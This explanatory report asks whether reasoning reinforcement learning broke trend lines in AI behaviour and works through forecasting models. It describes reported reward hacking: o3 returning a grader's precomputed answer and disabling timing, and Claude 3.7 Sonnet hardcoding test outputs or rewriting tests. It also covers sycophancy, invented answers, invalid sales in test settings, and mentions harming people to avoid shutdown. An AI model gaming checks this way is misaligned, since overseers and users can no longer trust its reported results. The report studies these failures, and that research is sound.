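# Did reasoning reinforcement learning break the trend lines of AI model behavior?

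## What reasoning training changed, and what a structural break is

Each new large language model behaves a little differently from the one before. For example, some state falsehoods less often than their predecessors, and some cheat more on programming tasks. Researchers measure these behaviors on fixed tests. The scores, ordered by release date, form a behavior series, and researchers can extend its trend line to guess how the next model will behave. The guess depends on the old and new scores coming from the same kind of process. In September 2024, developers began releasing models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It is an open question whether scores from before and after that change belong on the same line.

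### How developers build a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a network, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain its V3 model. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. It may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow one another on web pages.

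*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant, and the same stages became the usual recipe for chatbots. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, and the team used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

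These stages also changed behavior scores. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should add nothing to the text supplied, Ouyang and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 21% for the finished models, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reasoning training was therefore not the first change of method to shift a score, and a forecaster who treats everything before September 2024 as one trend is assuming that earlier changes did not disturb it.

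### One step of reasoning training

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching results a computer can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes tests. Papers often call it RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, the first developers to use it kept their methods secret until DeepSeek published a detailed account in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in enough detail to follow a single step.

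The training data includes 17,000 competition programming problems. Each has a description, constraints, a few sample inputs with the right outputs, and a set of hidden tests. The current version of the model attempts a problem 16 times, and the attempts differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. Each attempt is a long chain of thought followed by a program. A computer then runs the programs against the hidden tests.

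Suppose that four of the 16 pass, and that a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. (There is also a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required markers. If all 16 attempts do so, it cancels out.) The algorithm grades each attempt against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the four passing attempts, including their chains of thought, more probable and the twelve failing ones less probable. To keep the adjustment modest, it limits how much credit one update can give for changing an attempt's probability and penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model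 learns nothing from the problem. Each step covers 32 problems, or 512 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, went through 10,400 steps.

Guo and colleagues rewarded only the result and the format, not the reasoning itself, but the chains of thought grew steadily longer over training, and the model more often rechecked a step or tried another method. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported much the same pattern for o1, the company's first reasoning model, whose performance rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent on the chain of thought.

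RLHF and reasoning training can share most of this machinery but differ in where the reward comes from. RLHF uses a network's estimate of what people like, while reasoning training uses a rule, such as whether code passes its tests. Guo and colleagues chose rules for the reasoning tasks partly because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training.

Reasoning training also did not replace the older stages. After the R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand sample chains of thought, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more fine-tuning on mixed material, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer use could lead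 to reward hacking. Comparing R1 with an older chatbot therefore means comparing two combinations of training methods, and the checkable rewards are only one part of R1's.

### Reward hacking and hallucination

One of the two behaviors that matter most for this question is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is checked instead of doing what the task's author intended. Some papers call it specification gaming. In programming, the standard example is a program that prints the expected test outputs without solving the problem. If the tests pass, the reward is 1, and the update described above makes that kind of program more likely. This is difficult when the tests are hidden but much easier when the model can open or edit the test files, as a software agent often can.

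A rule-based reward has no learned judge for a model to exploit, but the model can still exploit the tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites whose original tests were not public, so Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs to generate new ones. They threw out tests that known correct solutions failed and kept tests that caught known wrong solutions. This filter is sensible, but it favors tests that catch mistakes people had already submitted, and a model under heavy optimization may find others.

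Signs of reward hacking appeared early. OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" when it released o1-preview, and Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has a section headed "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results. The idea is older than reasoning models, though. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) noted that RLHF can also produce reward hacking, since training for user satisfaction could yield answers that are too agreeable or inaccurate. The usual measure of reward hacking is the exploit rate, the share of test runs in which a model reward-hacks.

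Hallucination means stating something false as fact, and the hallucination rate is how often a model does so. Tests measure this rate on different tasks. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often a model added information that was not in a text it was given. PersonQA, a test OpenAI uses, asks for publicly available facts about people without providing a text. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so the two rates cannot form a single series.

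When a model declines to answer or responds "I don't know", it is neither right nor hallucinating, so OpenAI reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately. A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more, without becoming more accurate. It can also give more right answers and more wrong ones by attempting more questions.

### Which releases had reasoning training

Seven releases carry most of the evidence.

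| Model | Developer | Date | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | No |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | Yes |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | Yes, with a switch for the chain of thought |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | No |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Yes |

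Comparisons with o1 usually use GPT-4o (OpenAI, *Hello GPT-4o*, 2024) as the "before" model. GPT-4.5 came out more than five months after o1-preview, but OpenAI presented it as part of a separate line of development from chain-of-thought reasoning. According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI scaled up pretraining and then applied supervised fine-tuning and RLHF "similar to those used for GPT-4o", along with some new supervision techniques. Sorting models by release date would therefore wrongly group GPT-4.5 with the reasoning models.

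Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" mode, which users can turn on or off. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presents using one model for both quick and slow answers as a deliberate choice, where other developers had built a separate reasoning model. Turning the mode off removes the visible chain of thought but does not undo the training, so scores in the standard mode are an imperfect proxy for those of a model that never had it.

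The yes in o3's row does not show the scale of its reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI (2025) reported increasing training compute by roughly another factor of ten. OpenAI also reported training o3 to use tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and completely rebuilding its safety training data. Any difference in behavior between o3 and o1 therefore has at least three possible causes.

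R1 is the most useful of the seven to outsiders because DeepSeek (2025) released its weights under a license that lets anyone download, test and retrain the model.

Other developers followed quickly. Alibaba released a reasoning model in November 2024 and Google in December. By the day Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, could name only two big model families without a reasoning model, Mistral's and Meta's Llama. Mistral has since released one. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was merging its reasoning line with its GPT line, and Anthropic described both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as hybrid reasoning models. Reasoning is now standard in leading models. This makes the report's question harder to answer, because new leading releases add points almost entirely to the "after" side.

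### What counts as a break

A structural break is a change in the process that generates a series, so that one set of trend parameters no longer describes the data before and after it. The term comes from econometrics, where unnoticed breaks are a familiar cause of bad forecasts. For a single break at a known date T, the standard equation is:

y = a + b·t + d·D + g·D·(t − T) + error

Here y is the score, such as an exploit rate in percent, and t is the release date. D is 0 for releases before T and 1 from T onward. The error term covers all variation the trend doesn't explain, including chance in the test runs and the quirks of a particular model.

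Before T the switch is off, so the model is a straight line that starts at a and changes by b per unit of time. From T onward two more terms apply, and a series can show the effects of both. The coefficient d produces a level shift. It adds the same amount to every score from T onward, so the line jumps at T and, if the slope stays the same, runs parallel to its old path. The coefficient g produces a slope change. It multiplies the time elapsed since T, so it adds more with every later release and the slope becomes b + g. A slope change alone is easy to overlook at first, because a release at T still falls exactly on the old line.

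A third shape is a temporary departure, in which the score leaves its path for a few releases and then goes back to it. The equation as written cannot describe this because D never returns to 0. Describing it requires a switch that later turns off.

An invented series shows the difference. An undesirable behavior occurs in 20% of test runs for the first release and falls by 2 percentage points with each new release. Training changes at release 4.

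| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Level shift (d = 10) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Slope change (g = 3) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| Temporary departure (+10 for three releases) | 20 | 18 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 8 |

Suppose the level shift is what really happened, and a forecaster who has seen six releases fits one straight line through all of them. The best-fitting line has a slope of +0.57 points per release and predicts 22% for release 7, but the true value is 18%. A four-point error is perhaps tolerable, but the line rises even though the behavior became rarer at every release except the one where the training changed. A forecaster who allows for the jump recovers the slope of −2 and predicts exactly 18%.

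Allowing for a jump can make a forecast worse. Through release 6, the level shift and the temporary departure have the same values (20, 18, 16, 24, 22, 20), so no statistical method can tell them apart from those values alone. If the departure ends at release 7, the true value is 8%, and a forecaster who allowed for a permanent jump misses by 10 points. Real series are also noisy, and a handful of releases is little data for estimating the equation's four coefficients, or five unknowns if T is uncertain.

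The choice matters because people extend behavior trends to predict how future models will act. A company deciding how closely to supervise release 7 would plan for 22%, 18% or 8%, depending only on which of the six earlier releases it included in the trend and how it fit them. With real models, the company would also have to decide what the switch D stands for. GPT-4.5 counts as "after" if D marks a date, but as "before" if D marks a kind of training, in which case the two series overlap for a while.

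## Three answers: two series, one series, or no series

Forecasters can disagree about whether to use the switch in the trend equation. Those who think reasoning training started a new process will turn the switch on and fit two series, while those who think it intensified an old process will leave the switch off and fit one. More skeptical forecasters may doubt that the scores support any trend line. Few researchers have argued the question in these terms. Most of the relevant work is about reward hacking, hallucination or measurement, so claims about trend lines usually have to be inferred from it.

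### Two series: a new reward makes a new process

RLHF and reasoning training reward different things, so they strengthen different behaviors. A slope estimated on RLHF models reflects how developers gathered preferences and how those models responded to them. There is no obvious reason to expect the same slope in models that were rewarded for passing test suites.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe every training reward as a lossy compression of what developers want. Many different behaviors can get the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument. They argue that checkable rewards leave out how a model reached its answer, which encourages models to guess, invent their reasoning or misuse tools. They associate wordiness and flattery mainly with preference training, and rewriting tests mainly with coding agents and other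 models that use tools.

This difference affects forecasts. A person comparing two programs might notice that one just prints the expected outputs and rank it lower, but a test runner can't mark it down. If the argument is right, the exploit rate now depends on factors such as how thorough the tests are and whether the model can edit them, which had little influence on an older chatbot's scores.

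Scale may add to the effect. Yang, Yan and Wang (2026), in *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, note that large-scale reinforcement learning encourages extensive exploration, through which a model may find an easier path to the reward than doing the task. They list as an open question whether there are critical thresholds at which qualitatively new misbehavior appears. Such a threshold would be a textbook cause of a structural break.

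On hallucination, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so developers who optimize for those tests end up with models that bluff. Under this scoring, a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets 0 by abstaining. Guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same model would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points by guessing, so abstaining would be better.

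A step of reasoning training creates the same incentive. Suppose the question has a short factual answer and one attempt guesses it correctly. The update makes that guess more likely and any attempt ending in "I don't know" less likely.

That last step goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues claim. Their analysis covers language models in general, and part of it concerns pretraining, before any reward exists. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. RLHF also encourages bluffing, since it rewards confident answers regardless of correctness, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The incentive to bluff therefore predates reasoning RL, which makes the two-series case weaker for hallucination than for reward hacking.

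Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) come closest to stating the two-series view directly, in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. After comparing exploit rates within sibling pairs, they call reward hacking "a fundamental challenge arising from RL reasoning training". They make this causal claim themselves, but they did not fit a trend over time, so the claim that the series breaks is an inference from their work. They also leave open whether the exploit rate rises suddenly at certain points in training or smoothly throughout. If it rises smoothly, their finding fits the one-series view nearly as well.

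### One series: the same pressure in a larger dose

Models exploited flaws in their rewards before anyone trained them on checkable answers. The best-documented case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed preference data from Anthropic. Human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing for predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. In RLHF, raters' approval determines the reward, so a model that wins approval by agreeing with a mistake is reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also classify sycophancy as specification gaming.

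The older kind of reward hacking continued after reasoning models arrived. In April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula that makes "dose" precise. In an idealized version of RLHF, training reweights the answers a model would already have given:

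new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. At β = 1, the weight on agreement is 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54, compared with 0.8 for correction, so the model agrees 40% of the time. It agrees 65% of the time at β = 2 and 83% of the time at β = 3.

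The formula also applies to behaviors other than flattery. It gives the same numbers if we replace "agrees with the user" with "prints the expected outputs" and the reward model with a test runner. Two consecutive releases trained at β = 1 and β = 3 would score 40% and 83%. Plotted by date, these scores look like a break, although one formula with fixed parameters produced both.

The direction of the effect depends on the reward. Shapira and colleagues scored agreeing and corrective answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the others.

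This is also the weakest point of the dose argument. The formula describes what happens when β changes and the reward stays the same, but reasoning training changed the reward too. Shapira and colleagues themselves treat the two cases differently. They attribute bias in a preference reward to what raters like, and bias in a checkable reward to a badly specified check. A defender of one series can cite Wang, Tian and colleagues, who argue that any reward simple enough to optimize leaves out part of what people want, so the source of the reward is not the core problem. That explains well why both methods produce reward hacking, but it doesn't show that they produce it at the same rate or that the rate will change at the same speed.

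A forecaster who thinks behavior depends on dose should plot behavior against optimization pressure instead of release date, but developers seldom publish enough to do this. Even OpenAI's unusually specific figure for o3 is a ratio of compute, not β.

The one-series view can also rest on how developers respond to faults. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes that the early models with heavy reinforcement learning, including o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed worrying behavior. Leike was nervous enough in 2025 to write an internal memo about it. Later models improved even as reinforcement learning continued to grow, which Leike credits to simple, targeted fixes. For example, to stop misconduct such as harming people to avoid a shutdown, the Anthropic team added example answers, new reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the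 reward model.

If faults can become less common while the training that supposedly causes them increases, the amount of reasoning training cannot determine the rate of faults by itself. But Leike describes a departure from the trend followed by a recovery. A forecaster who fitted a single trend line to all models in early 2025 would have made poor predictions for several releases. Corrections also make the trend harder to measure, because training against a known fault lowers the score on tests for that fault whether or not the wider tendency has changed. Leike calls the main metric behind these claims very imperfect and warns that today's fixes depend on people being able to read and understand what models produce.

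*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) presents the broadest version of the one-series view. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, calls the graphs fake because they show intuitions rather than data. One shows capabilities improving exponentially, perhaps with a recent upward bend as AI speeds up its own development. Another shows alignment rising with capability. Barak writes that more capable models have also been more aligned on multiple measures, including how well they follow their developer's written specification.

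A further graph concerns a plateau in alignment that Barak thinks the field avoided. RLHF depends on people judging a model's output, so alignment might have stopped improving once models became too capable for people to judge. That would have been a slope change in the terms used here. Barak thinks models have arguably passed the point where human supervision is reliable and scalable, yet alignment has kept improving. Barak relates this to the absence of significant scheming (models covertly pursuing goals of their own), which lets developers use models to monitor one another. The essay doesn't mention reasoning training or any break date, so reading it as a case for one series is an inference.

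Barak also cautions that alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the higher stakes that come with more capable models, and that it remains far less reliable than high-stakes uses require. Developers still have to extend it from single conversations to systems of many agents. If models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would become hard. Barak denies that current models are aligned enough to take over alignment research. The fourth graph, the gloomiest, concerns society, which Barak considers unprepared.

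Barak's essay lists reward hacking and dishonesty among the problems that nobody has fully solved. A broad measure of alignment can rise steadily while one of its components jumps, so the essay supports a single trend line for alignment in general but provides much less evidence about the exploit rate.

Even the broad claim that more capable models are more aligned holds only on some tests, which is not enough to establish a general trend. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general capability and training compute, so more capable models would look safer on them almost automatically. Measures of sycophancy, however, correlated negatively with capability. Comparisons of successive models are also mixed. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found harm from Claude Opus 4.6 but none from its successor Opus 4.8 in 227 task setups,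 and the reverse in only seven. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families and found that misconduct fell in five and rose in four.

### No series: moving tests and scales without units

A forecaster can accept that reasoning training matters and still conclude that nobody can draw a trend line, because too much changed at once, as it did between o1 and o3. Researchers also changed their tests, since models that write and run code can misbehave in ways that a chatbot cannot.

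This leaves many modern behaviors without earlier measurements for comparison. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the safety benchmarks it surveyed, or 68%, rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges, where a model has no test file to edit. A low exploit rate on an old test of this kind is weak evidence of how the same model would have behaved as a coding agent. Researchers can fill the gap only by running old models on new tests.

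A deeper objection concerns the vertical axis. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 31. Exam marks usually rank people's ability correctly, but the gaps between marks don't measure how much their abilities differ. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

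One of Lewis's examples is the time horizon used by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability is measured directly in minutes, the 426-minute gain is larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is a moderately large step, and the data cannot determine which scale is right.

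The choice of benchmarks can also change the slope of a trend line. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, but Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multistep reasoning appeared then too. If the new benchmarks distinguish between reasoning models more sharply than the older ones did, steady progress could look like an acceleration.

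Lewis's argument is about capability, and only part of it applies to behavior. An exploit rate on one test has a real zero, so a model with a rate of 20% cheated twice as often as one with a rate of 10%. A company whose agents do exactly that kind of task cares about the rate itself. Lewis's objection does apply when someone uses the rate to describe a general tendency to cheat.

Lewis's objection also applies to the shape of the trend. Suppose exploit rates over five releases are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32%. In percentage points the increases are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the series seems to accelerate. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, because the rate doubles every time. A forecaster would therefore find a change in slope only on the first scale. A reversal doesn't depend on the scale in this way, because a rate that falls and then rises does so on every scale that preserves order. Evidence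 that reasoning training turned an improving trend into a worsening one would therefore survive Lewis's objection, but evidence that it only made a rising trend steeper might not.

Behavior is also harder to measure than capability because a model can have too much or too little of a trait. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless model picks the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10. Capability researchers usually model success with an S-shaped curve that rises with ability. The paper instead multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is highest in the middle range.

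The hallucination rate has the same problem, because a model that always abstained would get the best possible rate and be useless. The rate can still rank models by how often they state falsehoods, but not by how well they respond when they don't know the answer.

For safety as a whole, it is unclear even how models rank. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ranked twelve models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, which is no evidence of agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On another measure in that study, a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have outscored five of 21 real models. Combining tests does not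 remove the problem, because a model can raise its aggregate score by refusing more requests indiscriminately (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026).

These results weaken the case for a single "alignment" trend line more than the case for a series that tracks one behavior on one test. The benchmarks that disagree measured different things, such as obeying harmful requests and following instructions planted by an attacker, and Wang, Han and colleagues say the disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid.

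Better scales may be possible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated models' tendencies on one benchmark and used them to predict behavior on held-out tasks. One of the four tendencies was answering questions beyond the model's knowledge, which is close to what hallucination tests measure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies, with a common scale from −3 to +3. The levels come from written descriptions, so it is still partly a matter of definition whether the step from −1 to 0 equals the step from 0 to 1. But if researchers applied such a scale to both old and new models, the most extreme form of the no-series view would be hard to defend.

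### Forecasting the next release

An invented series shows how far apart the forecasts can be. Suppose seven releases from one developer have these exploit rates on a fixed coding test:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exploit rate (%) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 27 | 24 |

The forecast for release 8 depends on the answer a forecaster has accepted, and sometimes on how the developer trains it:

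| Assumption | With reasoning training | Without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Two series | 21% | 15% |
| One series, a single straight line | 32% | 32% |
| One series, back on the old path at once | 15% | 15% |
| No series | No forecast | No forecast |

The 32% forecast comes from fitting a straight line to all seven points. It is higher than any rate so far, even though the rate fell in each of the last two releases. Neither Barak nor Leike argues for anything like it. A forecaster who treats the data as one series and trusts developers to correct faults would expect the rate to return to the old path, which reaches 15% at release 8.

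That return could be gradual. If corrections keep removing three points per release, the forecast for release 8 is 21%, the same as the two-series forecaster's, so one more release might not settle the question. The rate would not meet the old path until between releases 9 and 10. After that, the rate would start rising again if the correction had only restored the old trend, while the line fitted to the reasoning models would keep falling.

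A model without reasoning training, like GPT-4.5, would not help to choose between two series and a return to the old path, because it should score about 15% in either case. A model with only a little reasoning training would be more informative. It should score near 21% if any amount of reasoning training produces the full difference, but only slightly above 15% if the difference grows with the amount of training.

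The no-series forecaster offers no number but predicts that the jump at release 5 will change greatly in size or disappear if researchers run all seven models on a second test of the same behavior. If the jump stays about the same on several tests, this position becomes much weaker. Until researchers have run those tests, the practical advice is to test release 8 directly and not rely on any trend line.

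### Four points of disagreement

The three answers differ on cause, persistence, timing and statistical power. The two-series view is right only if reasoning training itself changes behavior, beyond the effects of greater capability, new tools and different data. The change must also outlast the first few reasoning models, but Leike's account suggests that developers can reverse much of it.

Timing matters because even a real and lasting effect could have built up gradually or arrived with other changes in 2024. Using a switch set to September 2024 would then attribute the combined effect of several causes to one.

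Statistical power is a test's chance of detecting a real effect. With few releases that chance is low, and the patterns that do appear are often due to chance. Researchers often don't check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Wang, Han and colleagues saw the problem in their own data. Two of their safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

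## Does reasoning training itself increase reward hacking?

In the first half of 2025, METR repeatedly found new AI models cheating on its tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which METR published that June, focuses on OpenAI's o3. The model reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of test tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or in roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, METR eventually found reward hacking in every run.

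Some of the cheating took skill. When METR asked o3 to write fast code for a graphics chip, it wrote a program that found and returned the answer the grader had already calculated. The program also switched off the mechanism needed to time the run properly. The model had understood the request. METR asked it ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

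Anthropic had reported something similar in February. As a coding agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs that just returned the values a test expected, and sometimes it rewrote the test, usually after several honest attempts had failed. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, and its automated classifiers had found the same pattern in training transcripts. This attribution deserves some weight because Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could examine the training. But the system card gives no exploit rate and no comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic also reduced the behavior before launch, so tests of the released model probably understate how much reward hacking the training produced.

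### Why these reports cannot show the cause

METR's results cannot show whether reasoning training made o3 cheat, because METR had no copy of o3 without that training for comparison. METR also had not measured how often other models cheated, though it had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier ones. Its percentages for o3 describe an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

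METR suspects training as a cause because its tests probably look more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than the ones where they train models to follow instructions. That is plausible, but o3 was also more capable than its predecessors and had learned to use more tools. Either change could have let o3 cheat on tasks where an older model would simply have failed.

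The two rates for o3 are not fully comparable with each other either. On RE-Bench, METR's staff inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run on the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. HCAST caps its scores, so they had another model flag suspicious transcripts and checked those by hand. When METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the methods together found five real cases. Both methods found two of them, only the flagging model found another two, and only the search for high scores found the fifth. The published rates are therefore likely too low. The five cases also show that reward hacking on these tasks did not begin with reasoning models, since Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) before its first reasoning model.

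o3 cheated 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this was because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, because the tasks were harder, or because METR ran the model with different supporting software. None of these explanations involves training. A company that switched from tests like HCAST to tests like RE-Bench between two releases could therefore see a large jump in its trend line for exploit rates, even if the model hadn't changed.

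*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, presents training on checkable rewards as only a conjectured cause of reward hacking and calls a controlled training experiment the natural next step.

### Four sibling pairs

Two models form a sibling pair if they share a base model or an earlier checkpoint and only one of them received the reasoning training under study. Comparing them avoids many of the differences between unrelated models, such as size and pretraining data. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs of open-weight models in eight settings.

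Three of the settings involve coding. In the data-entry setting, a model has to complete several tasks from text files, but one of the files is empty and the checking program verifies only the format of the answers. A model games the specification if it makes up an answer instead of reporting the missing file. The other two coding settings use programming problems in which one of the tests expects a wrong output, so a model can pass every test only by gaming the specification.

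The five remaining settings need no programming. For example, a customer-service agent can withhold a rating link from angry customers, and a sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. In one of the two multiple-choice settings, the prompt tells the model that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.

The model with reasoning training had the higher average exploit rate in all four pairs, by a relative 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a 10% exploit rate to 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

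The coding figure probably exaggerates how much more inclined the models became to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues observed that models without the training struggled to make progress in some of the more complicated settings, including data entry, and so could not cheat there. In the programming settings, a model counts as cheating only if its program passes all the tests, so unless it fakes every answer, it must solve the rest of the problem. Greater ability alone would therefore raise the exploit rate in all three settings.

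Ability matters much less in the multiple-choice settings, where even a weak model can pick the answer described in the prompt as high-scoring. The 43% average increase in non-coding settings is therefore the better estimate of a change in inclination to reward hack, though it still partly reflects ability because the sales agent has to use a tool over several turns. The increase is still substantial, and it occurred on tasks that look little like the mathematics and coding problems in the training data, which suggests that the effect spreads beyond the training tasks.

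None of the pairs completely isolates reasoning training. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, for instance, also included supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards. The pair from OLMo 3, an open model, comes closest to adding a single step. Its developers took a checkpoint that had learned to reason by imitating sample chains of thought, then applied a form of preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%. But the sample chains of thought came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models also in the study. The OLMo checkpoint may have already learned some of their behavior by imitation, which would make the effect of the later reinforcement learning look smaller than it was.

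### Longer reasoning and cheating

Reasoning training might increase cheating by changing what a model is inclined to do, or by making it think for longer, which gives it more chances to notice a loophole. Varying how long a trained model thinks helps separate these explanations, because the training stays fixed.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models at low and high reasoning effort, which were 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six cheated more overall at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded invalid sales more often at high effort, while the Claude models did so less often.

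The two Claude models also had their highest exploit rates, or tied for the highest, with reasoning switched off. If cheating required a long chain of thought, switching reasoning off should have lowered these rates. The result fits the idea that reasoning training changes a model's tendencies whether or not it reasons before answering. It could also mean that Claude models treat the mode without reasoning as a different kind of task, as the researchers suggest. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a Claude model that never had reasoning training.

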